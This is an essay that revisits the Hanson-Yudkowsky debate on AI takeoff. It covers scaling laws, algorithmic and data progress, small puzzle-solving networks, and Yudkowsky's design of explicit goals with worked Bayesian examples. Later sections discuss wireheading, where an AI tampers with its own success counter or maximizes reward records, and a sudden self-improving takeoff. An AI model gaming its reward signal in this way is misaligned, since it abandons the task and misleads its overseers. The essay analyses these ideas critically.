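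Human knowledge entered the Dota system in other ways. Programmers wrote the rules for the order in which characters bought items. The system received the game's data directly, so it never had to interpret a picture on a screen, and it could play with only 17 of the 117 characters. Staff who knew the game also designed a reward for intermediate achievements such as collecting resources, which Berner and colleagues found important for successful training. When OpenAI rewarded only winning in a simpler, one-against-one version, training was about ten times slower and the system reached only a semi-professional standard.

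The Dota result therefore gives Hanson some support, though for a different reason from the reviewer's. A system that learns without human examples can still depend on people who know how to recognize progress. The final score was enough to train a system in Go, but in Dota, a longer and messier game, a good reward saved an enormous amount of trial and error.

### Language models and the human library

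Language models depend on human content much more than either game-playing system does. Developers train them on a large part of everything people have written and put great effort into choosing the mixture. The 2023 reviewer pointed out that Google's paper on PaLM 2 credited 18 people with work on the data, more than it credited with work on the architecture. The reviewer still called the question of human knowledge undecided, because it was unclear whether general intelligence would come from systems like GPT-4 or like AlphaGo Zero.

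One reader would have given this point to Hanson, on the grounds that the most useful systems relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly did not produce new knowledge themselves. Systems still rely on imitation in late 2026, because developers begin by training a model on human text. But the claim about new knowledge is out of date, since AI systems have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

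Leading models now combine the two approaches. They are later trained with reward on problems that a program can check, which resembles AlphaGo Zero's learning more than Cyc's. Hanson was right that a broad system would need a vast amount of human knowledge, at least with the methods found so far, but wrong to expect that people would have to enter much of it by hand. Learning from this knowledge does not seem to limit a model to what people already know.

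### Whether AI systems can share what they learn

If AI systems can easily exchange knowledge or improvements, a project that gets ahead will struggle to stay ahead. Yudkowsky noted that the AI designs of 2008 were so different that one system could hardly use anything another had learned. He thought sharing knowledge would be difficult even between two AIs with the same design, because if each learned about apples separately, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". Hanson replied that new technologies usually start out in many forms and then settle on one. Early cars, for instance, ran on steam as well as petrol. He expected AI designs to converge too, which would make sharing easier.

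Designs did converge, and most leading models are now versions of the transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Developers can also attach a network that processes images to one that processes text, or adapt a network trained for one task to a different one. The 2023 reviewer therefore called Hanson the clear winner.

Several readers raised a valid objection. The reviewer's best example of sharing was a method that merges two networks by averaging their parameters, so that values of 0.30 and 0.34 become 0.32. This works when both networks are adapted copies of the same original, because each parameter still has a similar function in both. If the networks started from different random values, the same parameter may have unrelated functions, and the average is usually useless. Other readers mentioned workarounds, such as training one model on another's answers.

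Hanson's prediction about standard designs still holds in 2026. Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about minds that learn separately, since there is still no simple way to transfer one model's knowledge to another. That may matter less than he expected, because anyone with a model's file can copy everything it learned, and competing companies can train on much of the same human text.

Hanson's view has held up better on the sharing of algorithms. Yudkowsky argued that an AI could rewrite its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with different code, so improvements would stay where they were made. By 2011 he had softened this a little, because chess programmers had learned from each other's techniques. An improvement to the transformer can now help with speech, text and images at any company that hears of it. However, Yudkowsky was describing an AI that modifies itself,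 whereas people found and spread the improvements the reviewer had in mind. His prediction has not been tested directly, but the varied and incompatible designs he based it on have largely disappeared.

### Hardware and the desktop estimate

Yudkowsky expected AI "to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware". The reviewer thought this was one of his worst predictions. The current boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. Its makers trained it in about a week on graphics chips, which let them use a much larger network than they otherwise could have. From then until 2020, the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled roughly every six months.

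OpenAI's Dota project is another example. Its researchers had expected planning over a 45-minute game to require fundamentally new methods, but they found that an existing algorithm was good enough when run at a large scale, which in 2018 meant 256 graphics chips and 128,000 processor cores. This is almost exactly what Hanson meant by running old methods harder.

Readers who defended Yudkowsky asked what would have happened if someone had sent today's ideas back to 2008 without today's chips. One thought that researchers with the 2017 transformer paper would have made a lot of progress quite quickly, while researchers with only the chips would still have had to invent the algorithms. Another pointed out that a laptop can run a language model, even though training it took far more computing power. The reviewer replied that laptop-sized models were much weaker than the best ones and could not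 keep learning, so they were not the human-level minds Yudkowsky had described.

Yudkowsky later blamed the heavy use of computing power on researchers' limitations, implying that a cleverer civilisation could have built human-level AI with far less. Nobody can rule that out, because his desktop estimate concerned the best possible design, not the designs people would find first. But the estimate was a poor guide to what developers would need, so the 2023 verdict against it still stands. Anyone who relied on it would have missed much of what drove progress.

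### Few insights and simple designs

Yudkowsky later said that events had gone further in his direction than he had dared to argue. In a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he said Hanson had expected developers to train separate systems for many fields. He recalled replying during the debate that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and can design cars anyway. He said GPT-3 had a simpler architecture and more general abilities than even he had predicted.

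The reviewer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find that argument. The closest match was a claim that a machine could hardly do human-level biology research without a whole mind that could also learn other jobs. This predicts that a machine with one such ability will have others too, and it has held up well, since the same models now write software, answer legal questions and prove theorems. But it does not imply that the design will be simple. In his 2002 paper, Yudkowsky had expected a complex one, with about as many interdependent parts as the human mind. Elsewhere he called it an unpleasant surprise that a system needs so little architectural complexity to start generalising.

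His claim that AI needed only a few more insights does not imply a simple design either. A few physical principles explain how to steer a rocket, but a rocket is a complicated machine. A simple design can also depend on many small discoveries. Berner and colleagues trained their Dota system for ten months, making more than twenty major changes to the game settings, the network and the reward along the way. They then trained a new system from scratch with the final settings, which took two months and about a fifth of the computing power. The new system won over 98 percent of its games against the original. Someone who saw only the second system could easily underestimate how much its makers had to learn first.

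Language models have a similar history. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, described GPT-4 as an improvement on GPT-3 in a hundred small ways, which fits Hanson's account of how technology advances. One reader disagreed, attributing most of the difference to more computing power and the engineering needed to use it, but neither is a brilliant new insight. Yudkowsky can reasonably claim that one system turned out to be good at many things, and Hanson that building it took big budgets and a large community of developers. The simplicity of the network surprised both of them.

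Foom has not had a fair test. The models that changed Yudkowsky's expectations improved because people made them larger and trained them better, and none rewrote its own code. He said this made it more plausible that AI could spend some time at interesting levels, short of superintelligence, before any foom began. Developers now use language models to help build the next ones, so the feedback he described has begun. But it depends on large companies with many people and chips, whereas he imagined a lone program overtaking the rest of the world.

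## How much of current AI's ability comes from program, data and computing power

The network inside a language model is simpler than either Hanson or Yudkowsky expected. But a simple program can do very little without text to learn from and chips to run on, so a fair account of a language model's size has to include the program, the text and the chips.

### One model in figures

Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote nanoGPT, a program of about 600 lines that can train a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Half of the lines define the network and half run the training loop. The program relies on large software libraries, but Karpathy later wrote a version without them in about 1,000 lines of C code. Companies' programs are much longer, partly because they have to coordinate thousands of chips, but the central calculation is similar.

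Few developers disclose everything about a model, but the Allen Institute for AI (not the Seattle neuroscience centre with a similar name) released Olmo 3 32B in November 2025 along with its training code and text. The model has 32 billion parameters and learned from a little under 6 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words, equivalent to about 4 trillion words. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters, so the total was about 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

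| | Olmo 3 32B | A person aged 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting instructions | About 1,000 lines for a bare training program | A genome of 750 megabytes |
| Adjustable connections | 32 billion parameters | About 100 trillion synapses |
| Language | About 4 trillion words | About 200 million words |
| Operations during learning | 10<sup>24</sup> | 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>, or more |
| Energy during learning | About 750,000 kilowatt-hours | About 5,000 kilowatt-hours |

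The person in the table is assumed to hear or read 20,000 words a day and to have a brain that uses 20 watts. The model's energy figure is also an estimate, based on chips that each do 400 trillion operations a second and draw a kilowatt, including cooling.

The language comparison is the most reliable. The model needed about 20,000 times as many words as a person, though this somewhat overstates the gap because a person also learns from seeing and handling things. The energy comparison is less reliable, since the brain's 5,000 kilowatt-hours were also used for thirty years of walking, talking and digesting food, whereas the model's figure covers only training. The first two rows are less reliable still, since only part of the genome concerns the brain and a synapse is more complicated than a single number. The range for the brain's operations comes from the two least detailed levels in Sandberg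 and Bostrom's 2008 estimates, and nobody knows whether either is right.

The table shows that a short program can produce broad ability, but so far only with enormous amounts of data and computing power. With a small network and a few billion words, the same thousand lines produce a model that writes fluent English that makes little sense. Nielsen doubted that anyone would find a program of under a thousand lines for general intelligence. Whether he was wrong depends partly on whether the 4 trillion words of training data count as part of the design. The later training with reward adds more code and more human judgement.

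Leading commercial models need more computing power than Olmo. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures released by Anthropic, puts most of the Claude models from 2026 below 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and many far below. These models therefore need no more than about a hundred times Olmo's computing power.

### Scaling laws

Developers track training with a number called loss. The loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it before seeing it. A probability of 2 percent gives a loss of 3.9, 50 percent gives 0.7, and 100 percent gives 0. The model's loss on a text is the average over its tokens.

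In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as networks, data and training compute grow. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted an improved formula in 2022:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and endless data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other letters are constants, and Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers who later re-examined the fit got somewhat different values.

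According to this formula, a network with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens of text reaches a loss of 2.58. Making both ten times larger takes a hundred times as much computing power and lowers the loss to 2.13. Another hundredfold increase in computing power lowers it to 1.91. So each hundredfold increase halves the distance to the floor of 1.69. A developer can keep improving a model this way without new ideas, but the cost grows very quickly.

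The formula predicts a model's loss, not its abilities. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models on its own code. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason usefully in steps. A newer model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which ability would appear at which loss. He also thinks the many techniques in modern AI mostly draw out what this one simple process has already produced.

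### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known explanation of why such simple methods win. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that can use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a subject. Building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but the hand-built parts hinder progress as computing power gets cheaper. Sutton's examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of moves beat programs designed to capture how masters think. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to benefit from computing power without limit, and advised researchers to build in only ways of discovering the world's complexity rather than the complexity itself.

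This is nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's 2002 plan for a mind with many carefully designed parts, and the record since 2019 favours Sutton. But his examples are all from contests where methods that relied on computing power had already won, and they don't show how much design those methods contained. Language models may not be a clean example either, since they learn from written human knowledge. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton was sceptical of them for this reason, and expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

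### Better algorithms or bigger computers

Researchers count operations instead of hours or dollars to separate better algorithms from better hardware. If an old method needs 100 times as many operations as a new one to reach the same loss, the new one is 100 times as efficient, regardless of chip speed.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 90 percent interval of 2 to 22 months. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about 22,000-fold over the whole period. If all of that gain came from ideas that work at any scale, someone with a modest computer could have benefited nearly as much as a large company.

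Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tested this experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They took a small modern transformer, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much extra training it then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the computing power. All of them together, including the transformer itself, made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time and carries forward a running summary. Allowing for untested improvements brought the gain to about 76-fold, far below 22,000.

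They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend is extended to the computing budgets of 2023, the LSTM would need about 350 times as much. A second change also matters more at large scale. Developers had followed Kaplan's 2020 advice to put most of a growing budget into larger networks, until Hoffmann's team showed that they should increase the amount of text just as fast. This multiplied the gain by 3.7, and everything else multiplied it by 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold gain counts equally, the switch to transformers and the increase in text account for 88 percent of the total.

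The large figures are extrapolated from networks of at most 29 million parameters, about a thousandth of Olmo's size, and few people have tried to find the best settings for a large LSTM. Ho's team had also looked for improvements that grow with scale and found them negligible, but in their historical data newer methods and bigger budgets usually arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate. I would not rely on the figure of 350, but the widening gap appears in the measurements themselves.

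If Gundlach's team is right, their finding gives both sides of the 2008 debate some support. A very small number of ideas produced most of the progress, much as Yudkowsky expected, but their full benefit came only with the expensive hardware that Hanson emphasized. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another reason for it. Researchers were scaling up computing power during this period, so they looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. If chips had stopped improving in 2012, they might have found better methods for small computers.

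Data is the other possible source of AI's ability. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, collected one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on different combinations. When training used 10<sup>19</sup> operations, six years of better text made it 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The 2025 collection drew on the whole web, and its makers used a trained classifier to select the most useful pages.

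Patel and Han tested their models on ten fairly easy sets of questions, mostly multiple choice, which may favor models trained on tidy English prose. They also warn that careful data selection probably matters less for large models, which can absorb poorer material, and that the main benefit of newer recipes may be that very large training runs no longer break down. Even so, their result weakens the case for crediting recent progress to clever programs, because much of the apparent improvement in algorithms came from better training data.

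The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, gives a different impression of how much small-scale training can improve. Volunteers compete to train a 124-million-parameter network to a fixed loss on eight chips as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements since May 2024 have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. But the contest measures time, not operations, so it also rewards using the chips more fully. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems (2026), cautions that what helps at this size may be very different from what matters in a model a thousand times larger.

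### The acceleration of 2026

Pachocki's figures also show that loss suddenly began to fall faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models and estimated from the data the date at which the trend changed. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

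A faster fall in loss could come from better algorithms, better data or more computing power, and the curve alone doesn't show which. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in smaller part to AI automating the work, though it says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models. A pseudonymous LessWrong user, gw (2026), suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled for two years to train larger models, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of saved-up research and unused computing power at once. This explanation fits the timing and doesn't require self-improving AI, so the sudden bend is weak evidence that foom has begun.

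Loss also doesn't reflect a large part of recent progress. Kaplan, now chief scientist at Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on the later training with reward. According to IT之家's account of Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from work done after the first stage of training.

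The first stage is still necessary. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, explains that training with reward began to work partly because models had already learned enough from text to succeed some of the time. A model that never solves a problem gets no reward to learn from.

### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

In 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, showed that a very small network can do a lot on the right task. Her Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters, less than a four-thousandth as many as Olmo, and solves puzzles from the ARC-AGI tests. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

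The network starts with a rough answer and a kind of scratchpad. It updates the scratchpad several times, using the puzzle and its current answer, and then revises the answer. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual competition, the network solved 45 percent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent in the harder ARC-AGI-2. Running one small network repeatedly uses extra calculation in place of some of the storage that a large model needs.

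Jolicoeur-Martineau expanded a small set of puzzles by training the network on about a thousand altered copies of each one, with the colours swapped or the grids rotated. The training data also included the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the test answers. To answer each test puzzle, the network solved many altered copies of it, and the most common result became its final answer.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) tested which parts of the published network mattered. The voting added about 11 percentage points to accuracy. Most of the accuracy was already there after the first cycle, so the repeated revision contributed less than the network's name suggests. The network also receives a label identifying each puzzle, and replacing it with a blank or random label reduced accuracy to zero. A later comparison, *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), found that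 repetition helped greatly with Sudoku and mazes, but that an ordinary network without it was already competitive on ARC-AGI-1. None of the systems compared reached 12 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

The network's dependence on labels helps show why its success does not settle whether a compact design can produce general intelligence. The network needs further training before it can attempt an unfamiliar puzzle, and no amount of ARC training will teach it to draft a letter or find a bus. A program can be tiny when its designer knows in advance what kind of problem it will face, but general intelligence is hard to engineer because nobody can list all the kinds of problems it will face.

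### Byrnes's undiscovered algorithm

Byrnes thinks today's methods need enormous budgets but intelligence itself does not. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argued that a fairly simple and much more powerful learning algorithm remains undiscovered, and that the human cortex proves it can exist. People developed language, science and technology without an older civilisation to copy, and he doubted that language models could do the same, because they get most of their ability by imitating human text. He expected a more brain-like method to need far less training compute than today's largest models. He also thought it would take little research to turn a version that looked unimpressive into one that surpassed people, so a small team might do it with hardly any warning. Yudkowsky made a similar but less detailed guess in 2008, that a desktop computer could run a human-level mind.

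A common objection is that someone would have found such an algorithm by now. Byrnes replies that the same objection could have been made to every successful method before it was found. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* strengthens this reply a little, because people who can afford more chips have less reason to look for a method that doesn't need them.

A better objection is that the brain itself may need a great deal of computation to learn. Even at 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the lowest of the 2008 estimates, a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in thirty years (about a billion seconds), as many as it took to train Olmo. The brain clearly learns from few words and with little electricity, but it may not learn with few operations. A method as good as the brain's could therefore still need a large computer to train, unless most of what neurons do is irrelevant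 to learning or engineers improve on the brain's method. If Zador is right, the brain also begins with useful structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce, and a new algorithm would have to do without that structure or have it built in.

The proofs that language models have since produced weaken Byrnes's doubts about imitation, but they do not show that a more efficient learner is impossible. Pachocki thinks AI could produce a great many improvements to the first stage of training as soon as 2027, because researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. A language model may therefore find Byrnes's algorithm, if it exists.

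### A readable program with unreadable content

One attraction of a short learning algorithm is that people could understand it, though they would not necessarily understand what it had learned. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed this difference in 2023 with a tiny transformer trained to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours. They knew every line of the training program and every parameter of the finished network, but they had to study the network closely to discover how it did the sums. It had learned to treat numbers as angles and combine them with trigonometry, although the program contained nothing about angles.

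One general reason to expect this is Legg's proof that a predictor able to learn every pattern up to some level of complexity must be about that complex itself. A short program can become a strong predictor by absorbing complexity from its data, but the complexity is then in what it has learned. Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, and good compression makes the learned content harder to read. Any obvious regularity left in a compressed file is something a better compressor could have removed, so a perfectly compressed file looks like random noise to anyone without the program that opens it.

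Real networks are far from perfectly compressed, so they contain some order for researchers to find, and Nanda's team did find some. A designer could also require a learner to store its knowledge in a tidier form. In Yudkowsky's billiard world, the concept of red was the centre and spread of a group of colours, which anybody could inspect. But a general intelligence would need millions of concepts, most of them without names and defined partly by one another. People could read Cyc's entries because people had written them, whereas a system that gathers its own knowledge has no such reason to use ideas we already have.

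## Explicit goals in place of pain, pleasure and emotion

Besides knowledge, a mind needs a way to decide what to do. People rely heavily on pain, pleasure and emotion for this. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky argued that a designed mind could use explicit goals instead, and would often choose better. If so, designers could leave out a large and poorly understood part of the human mind. Yudkowsky later disowned his writing from that period, but the book describes the mechanism in enough detail for readers to check the arithmetic.

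### Supergoals and subgoals

A supergoal is an outcome the system pursues for its own sake. The system pursues a subgoal only because it predicts the subgoal will help achieve another goal. A commuter, for example, opens her car door to get in, gets in to drive to work, and drives to work to earn money. If she loses her keys, she takes the train and no longer has a reason to open the car door.

Yudkowsky proposed giving each goal a numerical desirability and passing it back to whatever the system predicts will cause the goal. Suppose arriving on time is worth 100 to a commuter. If the train has an 83 percent chance of getting her there on time, and she will certainly be late without it, catching the train is worth 83. Going to the station has value only because it lets her catch the train, so it is worth nothing if a strike stops the trains.

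The system values an action only by what it predicts the action will cause. Umbrellas in the street are a good sign of rain, but handing out umbrellas won't bring a farmer rain. The system therefore values an action by the difference between what it predicts will happen if it acts and what it predicts will happen if it does not.

Subgoals are a shortcut for minds with limited computing power. A mind with unlimited computing power could predict how far each possible action would fulfil its supergoals, so it would need no subgoals. Real systems cannot look that far ahead. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, could not follow most positions to a win or a loss, so it counted pieces, which matter in chess only as a means of winning.

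Yudkowsky wanted the AI to have a single supergoal, called Friendliness, which meant roughly helping people and not harming them. The AI would improve its own code only because it predicted that a more capable AI would help people more. Plans that did nothing for Friendliness would have no appeal to the AI, so it would have no competing desires to overcome.

### The work that pain does

In its simplest form, pain is feedback that makes an animal less likely to repeat whatever led to harm. In people it also signals damage and forces them to pay attention. Yudkowsky thought evolution had attached these separate functions to one mechanism, and that a system able to reason about its goals could perform each one deliberately.

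His example is an AI that gets distracted while crossing a room, slips on a banana peel and breaks a toe. It can work out that the distraction caused the fall and might delay it again, so it relies more on the routines that were prompting it to look at the floor and less on those that distracted it. It also predicts that putting weight on the toe would worsen the damage and make it less able to cross other rooms, so it limps and arranges a repair. After a success, it can give more computing power to whatever helped, which is part of what pleasure does in people.

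Deliberate feedback could also be more precise. The AI might notice that a failed method had nearly worked, and improve it instead of avoiding it. Human pain can continue when the sufferer has nothing left to learn from it and can do nothing about it. Yudkowsky thought automatic feedback was an enormous advantage for an animal that could not reason, but no improvement for a mind that could.

Yudkowsky is more convincing about feedback than about attention. An AI cannot decide to think about its toe until something has drawn its attention there from whatever else it was doing. In his description of a young AI being punched, the AI's attention shifts simply because something unexpected and bad has happened. This shift comes before any reasoning from goals, so it is a simple emotion-like mechanism.

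### The monitor and the thunder

Yudkowsky argued that even an AI too primitive to examine its own thinking could use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, to get most of the benefit of pain and pleasure.

He imagines an AI alone in a room at night with a camera, a microphone and a monitor it can control. Its goal is a loud noise, which has a value of 100. During a storm it detects that flashes of a certain colour precede a noise by up to thirty seconds, and that brighter flashes precede louder noises. It can use the monitor to make a weaker flash, which has a value of −1.

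The AI has two hypotheses. It is 80 percent confident that flashes cause noises, in which case a flash will produce one 95 percent of the time. Otherwise, flashes and noises have a common cause, and flashing the monitor will do nothing. (This is the truth, since lightning causes both.) There is also a 1 percent chance that real lightning will strike at the right moment, and 95 percent of such strikes bring a noise. The AI calculates:

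Flash: 100 × (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.01 × 0.95) = 76.19

Do nothing: 100 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.95

Net desirability of flashing: 76.19 − 0.95 − 1 = 74.24

So the AI flashes the monitor, and hears nothing. To see what it should now believe, imagine 100 possible worlds. Flashes cause noises in 80 of them, and in 76 of those the AI would have heard one. The silence rules out those 76 worlds. That leaves 4 in which the hypothesis is true and 20 in which it is false, so its probability is now 4 in 24, or 16.67 percent. As a formula:

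P(hypothesis | silence) = (0.80 × 0.05) / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 1) = 0.1667

This step leaves out coincidental lightning, because the camera would see that the flash was brighter than the monitor could make. Repeating both calculations gives these results:

| Failed flashes | Confidence that flashes cause noises | Expected value of flashing | Net desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 76.190 | 74.240 |
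| 1 | 16.67% | 16.625 | 14.675 |
| 2 | 0.99% | 1.881 | −0.069 |

The AI stops flashing the monitor after two failures, although nobody built frustration into it. A system that spread desirability by association would instead come to treat flashes as desirable because they accompany noises, and would keep flashing the monitor whether or not a noise followed.

When the AI gives up depends on its goals as well as its beliefs. Flashing makes a difference only if the hypothesis is true, in which case it raises the expected value from 0.95 to 95, a gain of 94.05. The AI therefore stops when its confidence falls below 1 in 94.05, or about 1.06 percent. If the noise were worth 110 instead of 100, the AI would try a third time.

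The same method can also produce great persistence. Suppose programmers tell the AI that curiosity leads to a very valuable discovery about once in a thousand tries, and the AI starts out 98 percent sure they are right. After 1,694 failures in a row it will still be 90 percent sure, and its confidence will fall to 10 percent only after 6,086. Yudkowsky concluded that curiosity could be a subgoal and still be as persistent as human curiosity.

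He suspected, without proving it, that taking later attempts into account would never change the AI's decision. This is true if the AI wants only one noise, but if it wants two, a third flash becomes worthwhile. The flash has only a 0.94 percent chance of working, but if it worked, the AI would also learn how to make the second noise, which adds about 0.88 to the value of trying. AIXI's formula counts such gains.

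### Whether an instinct would be better

A man punched in the nose makes fists before he has thought about it. An AI would have no such instinct unless somebody gave it one. Yudkowsky suggests that a young AI that was punched might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. If a vandal pulled out some of a traffic-control AI's memory, the AI would notice that it had less memory for predicting jams but have no built-in idea that anyone had attacked it personally.

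To hit back for a reason, the AI would have to understand that the attacker meant harm, that people consider whether their victims will retaliate, and that hitting back could therefore prevent further attacks. This would be very hard to work out from nothing. But once the AI had done so, or had learned it from people, it could recheck the reasoning in a tenth or a hundredth of a second. It could then hit back only when that served its supergoals, and not, for instance, when a patient had struck it during a seizure. (Yudkowsky did not want a Friendly AI to hit anyone. He chose retaliation because it was easy to explain.)

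Yudkowsky then asked whether the AI should turn this reasoning about retaliation into an instinct to save time. People need ready-made reactions because their neurons are slow, but on a computer chip, one more step at the start of a thought adds almost no delay. He estimated that an instinct would be between 0.01 and 1 percent faster, since most of the work is deciding how to move or what to say. It would save about a millisecond, but the AI would sometimes retaliate when its own goals required restraint. An AI judging by its present goals would almost certainly reject the instinct. He thought the same applied to other human drives, and that a useful behaviour does not have to become a separate desire.

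This argument depends on rechecking being quick. Current language models reason explicitly by producing text one piece at a time, which can take seconds or minutes, so a ready-made reaction could save them much more than a millisecond.

Yudkowsky also accepted that some rules should apply regardless of context. People who always leave for the airport half an hour early usually waste the time, but they allow for delays they would never have thought of. He wanted the AI to have a similar rule against attacking people, which would hold even when an attack seemed like a good idea. He regarded such rules as subgoals, because the AI could understand why they were worth having. But when the AI had to choose, they would work much as fear or conscience does, blocking an action without a new calculation.

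### Whether every mind would chase its own pleasure

Some people object that any sufficiently intelligent mind will end up maximising its own pleasure, or whatever internal signal marks success. A traffic AI that counts the jams it has prevented could set its counter to a trillion. Yudkowsky calls this failure wireheading, a word that suggests a wire into the brain's pleasure centre.

He replies that even in people, the anticipation of pleasure affects a decision, because the pleasure itself arrives too late. A designed mind also doesn't need a separate success signal, since "the jam has cleared" can be an ordinary belief. And if every indicator replaced the thing it measured as the AI's goal, the counter would soon be replaced too, and the AI's only goal would be to believe that the counter was high.

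His main reply is that the AI judges possible futures by its current goals. The traffic AI's goal is to keep traffic moving, so it evaluates the idea of setting its counter to a trillion by how well traffic would then move. It predicts jammed roads and a useless controller, and treats the idea as a fault to guard against. In the same way, a mother who loves her children would refuse a pill that made her blissfully indifferent to them.

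This is a good answer to the claim that wireheading is inevitable, but only if the AI's supergoal is about traffic rather than the counter. AIXI, by contrast, is defined to maximize reward. By 2004 Yudkowsky was warning that an AI whose fixed target was a reward button might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its total reward. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he added that nobody knows how to use reward in training to give a system goals about particular things in the world rather than about the signals it receives.

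### What the thunder example leaves out

The AI in the thunder example starts with two hypotheses, one of which is correct, and knows what each predicts. In an ordinary room it would have to think of the hypotheses first. If just thirty things might matter, such as whether the lamp is on or the window is open, there are more than a billion combinations. Yudkowsky acknowledged that inventing a line of reasoning takes enormous computing power and that only retracing it takes little. His argument that explicit goals need very little computing power therefore applies mostly to retracing.

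The AI also learns within twenty seconds that its flash has failed, and only one action could have caused the failure. Suppose instead that a plan has ten steps, each of which works 90 percent of the time, and that the plan fails if any step does. After a failure, the chance that a particular step went wrong rises from 10 percent to only about 15 percent. This is the correct result from Bayes' theorem, but it is very little help to the AI in deciding what to change. Many AI systems therefore also learn a value function, which estimates how promising a situation is before the final result arrives.

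Yudkowsky claimed, without giving measurements, that a well-designed AI with his kind of goal system would never be more than 1 percent slower than one based on association. He soon conceded that designers would have to complicate the scheme considerably before it could work in a real mind, because computing power is limited.

Explicit goals might replace the frustration that makes people give up, but even Yudkowsky's own design needed fast signals to direct its reasoning. In one of his examples, an AI has to think more carefully before dropping a refrigerator from a third-storey window than before opening a bottle of Coke. It cannot check every action thoroughly, so it has to recognise which ones might be dangerous. People do this at a glance, and Yudkowsky thought an AI with 32 fast processors might be worse at it by several orders of magnitude. He suggested using quick rules of thumb to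 form a plan, then testing whether the finished plan was the kind that needed a careful check. That test would serve part of the purpose that fear serves in people.

### A short rule and a long list of values

The basic rule for choosing an action fits on one line. Choose the action a with the highest value of:

Σ<sub>w</sub> P(w | a) × U(w)

Here w is a possible outcome, P(w | a) is its probability if the AI takes action a, and U(w) is its desirability. The sum covers every possible outcome. A program for this rule can be very short, but the rule is useless without U, which may be very long if it has to cover everything people care about.

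Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that human psychology contains hundreds of drives. Even if programmers could turn ten of them into perfect commandments, the AI would disregard the rest. It might, for instance, keep people safe by taking away their freedom.

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry on a reference site that carries much of his later thinking, illustrates this with a list by the philosopher William Frankena that includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. People seem to value all of these for their own sake. Some may also be means to happiness, as freedom often is, but a very powerful AI whose only goal was happiness would not need freedom. It could fill the world with brains set to maximum happiness.

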